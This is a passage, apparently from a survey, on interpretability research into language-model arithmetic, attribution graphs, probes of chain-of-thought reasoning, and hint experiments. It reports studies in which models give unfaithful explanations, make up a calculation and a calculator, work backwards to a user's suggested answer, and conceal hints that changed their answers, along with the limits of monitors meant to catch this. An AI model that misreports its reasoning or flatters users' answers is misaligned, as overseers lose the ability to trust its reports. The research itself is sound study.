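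Researchers can also attribute outputs to SAE features instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests these attributions by steering 116 features and measuring the effects. SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features, modestly predicted the size of the effects, with a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28. Integrated gradients did about the same. Neither method significantly predicted the direction of the effects, but the weights of a linear probe did, with a correlation of 0.41.

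So the older warnings about configuration, model and type of cue still apply. None of these newer tests repeats, on a large language model, the experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut that the user didn't suspect.

### An influential token is not a rule

Even a perfectly accurate attribution gives only a number for each token. Different rules can produce the same numbers. Suppose two tokens each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and compare two models:

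f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The model f outputs 1 only when both tokens are present, while g adds 0.5 for each token present. Integrated gradients gives each token 0.5 in both models. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, while the gradient of g is 0.5 throughout. The same holds for x₂. Removing the second token lowers the output of f from 1 to 0, but that of g only to 0.5.

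Bastings and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their test counts an attribution as correct if it highlights both tokens of an ordered pair, even though the highlighting doesn't show that the order matters. They restricted the test to rules about particular tokens partly because people would struggle to recognise a more abstract rule from a few highlighted words. A token can also score highly for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their method scored "10" higher than "4" in the rating "4/10", because the model can evaluate the rating only after processing both numbers. They warn that a full stop could score highly merely because the model has gathered information from the whole sentence at that token.

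The HANS heuristics are particularly hard to detect with attribution maps. Given "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model that only checks for shared words and a model that works out who visited whom both depend on "doctors", "visited" and "lawyer". An attribution map could highlight the same three words for both models, even though their answers would differ.

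## Arithmetic done by rules of thumb

For simple arithmetic, researchers have gone beyond attribution maps and traced much of the model's calculation. Arithmetic is convenient to study this way because they can run a model on every sum in a range and plot which sums activate a given neuron.

### Finding the neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate with a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or recall memorised answers. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, which treats any whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" therefore has four tokens, and the model has to produce 158 in one step, without writing out intermediate steps.

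To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on this prompt and on another, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched the activations of one attention head or MLP layer from the second run into the first. A part matters if patching it makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely. Only a few attention heads mattered, and the three most general copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer at that position. A linear probe could recover the answer with high accuracy only there, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

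Nikankin and colleagues then replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations. The circuit alone scored 0.96 on a scale where the full model scores 1. The scale compares the correct answer's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) with the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer's logit is slightly below a wrong one's, the circuit gets the problem wrong but still scores close to 1, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that it got 96 per cent of the answers right.

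Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep the score high. When the researchers plotted the activations of these neurons for different pairs of numbers, many showed simple patterns:

- **Range.** One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.
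- **Remainder.** A neuron activates when a number leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even.
- **Digits.** A neuron activates when a number has, say, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- **Equal numbers.** A neuron activates when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, some of these neurons promote the answer 0.
- **Several results.** In division, a neuron may promote a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

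Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of suitable answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers.

The researchers wrote this list of rules after looking at the neurons, then matched neurons to rules automatically. A neuron fitted a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the sums that activated the neuron most. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one rule. With so many possible ranges and remainders, some neurons might fit by chance, so knockouts provide better evidence.

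### One subtraction, rule by rule

Each rule favours many answers, and the right answer wins because more rules favour it than any other answer. In the table below, the first rule belongs to the real neuron in layer 24. The other rules and all the scores are invented.

| Rule that 226 − 68 activates | 158 | 168 | 148 | 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
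| Result ends in 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Result leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If these totals are logits, a lead of 3 makes 158 about 20 times as probable as each of the others (e³ ≈ 20). Without the second rule, 158 has a total of 6 and 168 has 5, so the answer is still right but less certain. With neither range rule, 158 and 228 tie at 4, because both end in 8 and leave remainder 4.

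When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule of thumb, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other sums. Removing neurons from several rules that fit a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't fit. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from matching rules brought accuracy close to zero at every public training checkpoint they tested.

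The full Llama model got 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules matched the problem, on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A monitor that only checked whether such rules were active would therefore detect them in both right and wrong answers.

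### Building an attribution graph

A list of neurons does not show how one rule feeds into another, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address both problems with attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt and one output token, of which internal features contributed to which others. (Other researchers use the same name for graphs that connect sentences.) The researchers build it as follows:

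1. **Train a substitute for the MLPs.** They use a cross-layer transcoder. It works like an SAE, except that it predicts what the MLPs will output. The features in layer k read the residual stream and have activations aₖ. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is m̂ₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, where the sum runs over layer l and all earlier layers, and Dₖₗ is a learned matrix. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.
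2. **Swap it in.** Using m̂ₗ in place of each MLP's real output gives a replacement model.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** At each layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns (which tokens each head reads from) and the scaling factors at their values in the original run. The replacement model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
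4. **Calculate the connections.** With these things fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions. Feature s contributes aₛwₛₜ to feature t, where aₛ is its activation and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5.
5. **Prune.** They keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
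6. **Label and group.** People label the features from example texts and group similar ones.
7. **Test.** They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential, because a model and its replacement can give the same output by different routes.

### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on a range of tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths.

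One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, written _6 + _9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

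The _6 + _9 feature is like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before its threshold is applied, a feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers, giving a total of u(a) + v(b) + c. Suppose a single feature is active whenever the sum is 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must both be positive, so u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c is positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same expression, so at least one of them must be positive, and the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that picks out particular combinations.

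The interventions supported the graph's two paths well, but not all of its details. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

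Lindsey and colleagues also found the _6 + _9 feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for _9 + _9 changed the model's predicted year to 1998.

### The carry that Claude reported

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the original answer in this conversation had the same features as before. The extra ten from 6 + 9 affects the size estimate, but the graph has no separate step for carrying it.

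The explanation is unfaithful by the standard of Barez and colleagues, even though the answer is right and the method described is valid. Someone who reads only the text would find nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

Claude gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. A model that writes its working first can use it to reach the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied both internal and written carries in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its later training.

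Linear probes recovered the carries from the activations, but changing the carries was much harder. Dalton chose pairs of sums where switching a carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of 64 pairs at an early checkpoint and 12.5 per cent at the final one. Simple patching never worked. The activations therefore represent the carry, but there is little evidence that this representation causes the answer, although the interventions may have targeted the wrong place or form.

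The written working was more clearly useful. All three checkpoints answered more accurately when given working from the final checkpoint, which had been through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When Dalton blocked the model's attention to individual steps, blocking those that apply a carry affected later predictions more at the final checkpoint than at the first. The middle checkpoint was about as sensitive as the final one, but its working gave no comparable gain in accuracy, so depending on the written steps does not guarantee a better answer.

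### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to compare three calculations that Claude wrote out:

- **A real calculation.** Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph traced its answer to a computation of the square root of 64.
- **A made-up number.** Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which means making something up without regard for the truth.
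- **Backwards reasoning.** Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph traced this number to the user's 4 and to the 5 that Claude was about to multiply by. In effect, it divided 4 by 5 to find the number that would lead to the suggested answer.

The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 doesn't look absurd. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8, which is good evidence that these features caused the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning always ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem and at the correct answer in the square root problem.

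This last test uses only paired prompts, so it would have revealed the dependence on the hint without a graph. The graph also shows how Claude used the hint, but not why, because it treats the attention patterns as given. The evidence for the made-up number is weaker, since it relies on not finding a calculation in a graph known to be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues accept that Claude might have been doing something they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. They also had a clear idea of what they were looking for, and leave open whether similar signs of unfaithful reasoning appear across prompts. An automatic monitor would need such signs.

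### Can a method that generalises be a shortcut?

Relying on the user's suggestion to find a cosine is clearly a shortcut, because the suggestion does not determine the cosine. It is harder to say whether adding by rough size and last digit is also a shortcut.

The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum, and different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. So if the size estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is the answer. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 gives the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. Because the two paths together add correctly when the estimate is good enough, the method is more like computing 99 × 37 as 3,700 − 37 than like checking for shared words in HANS. A single rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", doesn't determine the answer, but the whole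 set may.

Whether the set of rules is a shortcut therefore depends partly on the range of numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, still failed on longer numbers even when its internal representations of the digits improved. This would be expected of a local method, but the paper points out that longer numbers also test whether a model can represent them at all.

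Another test is to change a problem's format, since a model that relies on superficial cues should need different cues for each format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The 8B model got 75 per cent of multiplications right as symbols, 97 per cent as code and 65 per cent as word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, whereas copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

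Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. Their patches do show that the shared neurons can produce the right answer in each format. But the patches cover late layers, where a probe can already recover the answer, so they may only be inserting the finished answer, and they do not show what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

The separate rules may be parts of something more systematic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama represents sums by their positions on circles. On a circle of ten steps, 6 is at 0.6 of a turn and 9 is at 0.9. Adding them gives 1.5 turns, which ends at the same place as half a turn, the position of 5. Probes trained on ordinary addition detected circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and similar patterns when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays. Nikankin and colleagues regard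 such circles as only part of the mechanism, which also includes many rules that build on them.

The answer may also differ between models. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that splits numbers into single digits might calculate differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this with models trained from scratch on addition. The models developed circular representations when numbers took up several tokens, but when each number was a single token, several strategies worked and the representations that emerged varied with the training algorithm.

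A model can use a shortcut and proper reasoning at the same time. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found an example outside arithmetic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude inferred Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas, and replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But the attribution graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. A monitor that detected only those connections would wrongly report that Claude had skipped the reasoning.

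### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Part of the problem is that the replacement model is imperfect. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. This test was fairly hard because it excluded cases where the original's confidence was above 80 per cent.

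The error terms make up the difference on a given prompt, but they appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a scrambled-text request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find out what had led the model to refuse.

Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature just after the "(B)" in the question, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A later extension of the method traces some of these attention steps, but many questions remain open.

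The graphs can make a route look shorter than it was, which is a particular problem for detecting shortcuts. Cross-layer transcoder features can write to many later layers at once, so one feature can stand in for a long chain. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer found a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model works through such a chain, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

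Even the feature labels can be wrong. The researchers first thought, from the example texts alone, that the _6 + _9 feature represented any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a check that isn't available for most tasks.

The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released open-source tools that generate the graphs automatically for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and a separate library from the research group EleutherAI. These tools make graphs easier to produce, but a person still has to interpret them.

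## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

When Claude worked backwards from the cosine a user had suggested, it had the result before it wrote the intermediate steps. To find this out, people had to interpret an attribution graph by hand. It takes less work to train a probe to predict the model's final answer, apply it at each point in the chain of thought and plot its accuracy.

If a probe's accuracy is high from the first word of the reasoning, the activations already contain the answer or something correlated with it. If accuracy rises only as the steps appear, the model is probably working out the answer as it writes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, call the first pattern think-to-talk and the second talk-to-think.

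### Sums with one step and with several

They tested this on strings of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model sees three solved examples, then copies out the equations, works out that B is 5, substitutes it and ends with A = 6. Every value is a single digit. The problems come in five levels, which differ in the number of steps, the order of the equations and whether they include an equation the answer doesn't need. The researchers used 10,000 problems to train a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. They counted a value as computed once a probe at some layer passed 90 per cent accuracy.

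In the preprint, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to solve the one-step sums while reading the question and to leave the longer calculations for the chain of thought. The published version has a new title, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), and a different conclusion: the model computes even the one-step sums during the chain. These are the best probe accuracies before the chain begins, in per cent:

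| Value | Steps needed | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in the problem above | 1 | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| A in the problem above | 2 | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| A value the answer doesn't need | 1 | 99.1 | 43.7 |
| A in a three-step problem | 3 | 25.1 | 18.1 |

In the published version, no sum in the test problems occurs in the training problems, which probably explains much of the drop. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits have a single-digit result, so each would occur about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. A probe could learn that the activations for "2 + 3" go with the label 5 even if the model had not added them. On unseen sums, the published probes still reached 100 per cent a few tokens before the model wrote the value, so they could generalise once the model had done the sum. The 50.5 per cent for B is well above chance for ten digits and may reflect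 partial information, such as the rough size of the result.

The two versions also interpret the unneeded value in opposite ways. The preprint describes a model that calculates everything by brute force and then uses only what it needs, while the published version suggests that the model efficiently skips the unneeded sum.

The interventions also changed. In the preprint, Kudo and colleagues took activations from a problem with B = 2 + 3, patched them into one with B = 2 + 4, and let the model write its own chain. The final answer always changed to match the first problem. But the patch covered the last digit of B's equation, where the two problems differ, so it may have carried over the digit 3 rather than a finished sum. The researchers then applied the same patch but made the model continue from the chain for B = 2 + 4, and the final answer always followed that chain. The patched activations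 therefore affected the answer only through the written steps.

For the published version, Kudo and colleagues patched one equation and four layers at a time, and held the preceding text fixed. Patching B's equation in the question had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen wrote in its chain of thought, but patching the chain's own copy of the equation did affect it. They conclude that the chain is faithful to the answer, at least in this setting. This covers only one of the things Barez and colleagues require of a faithful explanation, that the conclusion depends on the steps.

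A low probe score before the chain also doesn't mean the model needs the chain. Qwen was still right 77.8 per cent of the time when it had to give the value of A immediately.

### Questions that need little reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used four yes-or-no tasks, some of which a model can answer from general knowledge. Their probe direction is the mean activation vector before "yes" answers minus the mean before "no" answers, taken at the last token before the chain of thought. They tested it on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters:

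| Task | AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The probe did worst on the logic task, where writing a chain of thought also tended to help most. On that task, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. As in the published arithmetic results, the answer is harder to predict before the chain is written when the task requires working out.

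When the researchers then replaced each chain with "...", at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading chains had a larger effect, and on anachronisms they changed more than half of the answers in every model. The models often followed a misleading chain on that task even though they didn't need one, so an answer that a probe can read early may still change.

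Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along random directions of the same length. Some steered models made up facts to support the new answer, and one wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice between yes and no, but weaker evidence that the model settled its answer early, because Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, while the model was writing its reasoning.

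### Reasoning that continues after the answer

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often go on for many paragraphs after they could have answered. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call a chain performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions, and compared three ways of finding the answer partway through:

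- **A probe.** It takes a weighted average of the activations so far and learns which tokens to weight most. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did hardly better than chance.
- **Forced answering.** The researchers cut off the chain and prompt the model to choose an option.
- **A chain-of-thought monitor.** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text so far and reports which answer the model has settled on, if any.

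On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured performativity as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227), so much of its reasoning on hard questions may also be performative. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, for which the MMLU questions are harder, had a smaller gap between probe and monitor early in the chain.

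On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90 per cent probability to one option before DeepSeek-R1 began its chain of thought. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

The researchers discouraged the monitor from working out the answer itself, because they wanted to know what it could learn from the text. The gap therefore doesn't show that activations predict the answer better than text does. Another capable model could probably answer many of the MMLU questions from the question alone, which would be a much easier way to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers.

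Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. They cut each remaining chain after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no chain, and then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92 after successive sentences. The largest jump comes at the third sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. They count the model as having a guess when its confidence is more than halfway from the first value to the last, here above 0.56. They call a guess that differs from the eventual answer a mid-guess.

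Most chains had one sharp jump. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. Depending on the dataset, the boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B and 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because the excluded questions are probably the kind that make MMLU chains look so performative.

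To test whether text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5 and made the model answer again. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 61 per cent of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95 per cent if they came after. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27 per cent of runs for changes before the boundary and 72 per cent for changes after.

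They call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, because changing half of the numbers in that text altered 28 per cent of answers. The comparison is also uneven. The runs with early changes stopped at the boundary, so the model had only damaged text to work from, while the runs with late changes kept the first part intact.

Some expressions of doubt are genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, Boppana and colleagues found about 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per step when the probe was confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. But these expressions did not reliably occur near changes in the probe's prediction, so a monitor can't treat "wait" as a sign that the answer is about to change.

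### Correct answers, coming errors and steps that matter

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is right, rather than which answer it will give. Reasoning models often propose several answers in one chain, so the researchers split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash checked each attempt's answer against the correct one, and a small classifier learned to predict the result from the last-layer activations at the end of the attempt.

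The tests covered six open models, three mathematics datasets and one set of logic puzzles. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0.67 on the logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 0.56 on logic, barely above guessing. A probe trained on logic transferred better, reaching 0.74 on MATH. Stopping the model at the first attempt that the MATH probe scored above 0.85 saved about 24 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent.

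Other probes could partly predict whether an attempt would succeed before the model had finished it. Their accuracy was 65 per cent a tenth of the way through and peaked at 79 per cent. However, about 77 per cent of this model's attempts on MATH were right, so a monitor that always predicted success would nearly match the peak. Some of the signal may also reflect how hard the problem is. A correctness probe is therefore a useful baseline for any probe meant to detect something more specific, such as a shortcut.

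In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) treat a probe's successive outputs as a curve, called a probe trajectory. They predicted whether a response would be harmful or a mathematical answer wrong in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A probe on single tokens was too unstable to use because its output changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens. They fixed this by keeping a running maximum of each value in the probe's hidden layer. On harmful responses, taking the maximum over all tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone.

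A second classifier then used features of the curve, such as its trend, its volatility and where it ended. In mathematics, the largest gains came on GSM8K for two Gemma models whose original probes were very weak. Across all the models, the original probes had AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. Reversing the worst probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.69, so some of the gain may not come from the shape of the curve. For the five Qwen and Llama models, a classifier trained on one mathematics dataset gave no gain on the other.

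Predictions of harm improved gradually over the chain of thought, but predictions of mathematical errors were nearly as good after 5 per cent of it as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately. But the model has barely begun to solve the problem by then, so it seems at least as likely that the classifier is detecting that the problem is hard.

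Another kind of probe looks at individual steps. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, count a step as important if the model no longer reaches the right answer without it. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, keeping only problems that the model usually failed without a chain of thought. They cut off each chain once it was enough for the model to answer correctly, then deleted sentences, starting with those that gradients suggested had the least influence. On average, the model needed only 18 to 31 per cent of the steps to reach the right answer.

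Probes could tell important steps from removable ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy, using only activations up to the end of the step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the same text, was right at most 60 per cent of the time, but unlike the probes, it had not been trained on labelled steps. A small text classifier trained on the labels came closer to the probes but was still less accurate. This is some of the better evidence that activations provide information beyond the text, but an important step can contain a shortcut just as easily as sound reasoning.

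### Why an early answer is weak evidence of a shortcut

If a probe finds "B" in the activations at the start of a chain of thought and the model ends by choosing B, the model may have already known the answer. DeepSeek-R1 could remember what "New World Order" meant, and remembering a fact is a legitimate way to answer a question about it. Its written deliberation may be misleading, but the probe doesn't show which cue, if any, the model used.

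The probe may also have detected a first guess that the model could still change. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which DeepSeek-R1 began with the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. If the first guess had been right, the check would not have changed the answer, and the same reasoning would have looked performative. In the work of Scalena and colleagues, many of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains also contain intermediate guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, that the model later dropped.

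A third possibility is that the probe has learned which answers usually go with which questions. If most sentences that mention a certain footballer are plausible, a probe can predict "yes" from the name. A classifier trained only on the question text would show how much of the probe's score could come from such patterns, and only the probe's margin over that classifier would be evidence that the activations contain further information about the answer.

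Even when the activations contain the answer, the model may not yet give it when asked. Dalton calls this the difference between decodability and commitment. In his addition experiments, probes could recover the carries from the prompt, but the answer the model gave when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end of the chain.

Truncating the chain directly tests whether the answer is already settled, because it shows what the model would answer at that point. But as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt for an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. Accidental truncation can distort results more. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an initial limit of 1,024 tokens misleadingly suggested that reasoning made an open model less likely to commit to a wrong answer. Of the 35 reasoning responses without an answer, 31 had run out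 of tokens, and the apparent benefit disappeared with a limit of 4,096.

Unlike truncation, editing shows whether later text can still change the answer. A third method is to remove an answer's direction from the activations. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. But this doesn't show that the answer was settled in advance, because a model needs to represent an answer to write it, whether it found the answer early or late.

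None of these tests identifies the cue that led the model to its answer. In one example from *Committed Before Reasoning*, the model was asked how to get to a car wash. Its response compared walking speed, weather and effort, mentioned once where the car might be, and recommended walking, which would leave the car behind. Identifying the cue would require paired prompts that vary details such as the distance.

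## Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

In the hint experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question in two prompts, one without a hint and one with a hint towards a particular option. If the model's answer changes to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, biasing prompts with cues such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to solved examples in a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints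 more, they mentioned using them under 2 per cent of the time.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models, always pointing to a wrong option. The hints changed 10,276 answers. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as judge, the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases, ranging from 40 to 90 per cent across models. The rate was 79 per cent when the prompt said the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54 per cent when it said a Stanford professor had suggested the answer, and 36 per cent when it said the model had given that answer before.

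DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 per cent of hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and his judge's criteria broader, and the model may also have changed. The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 83 per cent overall. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds the largest disagreement, 43 percentage points, for the professor's hint. A model may write that the professor suggests B and then argue for B on other grounds, which mentions the hint without admitting that it affected the answer.

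### Omission and incompleteness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The three small models tested left the hint out of at least 80 per cent of their explanations for changed answers. But over 16 sampled responses to a question, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 0.9 chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. The chance stayed below 0.5 for the other two models, and sampling more responses hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints in metadata.

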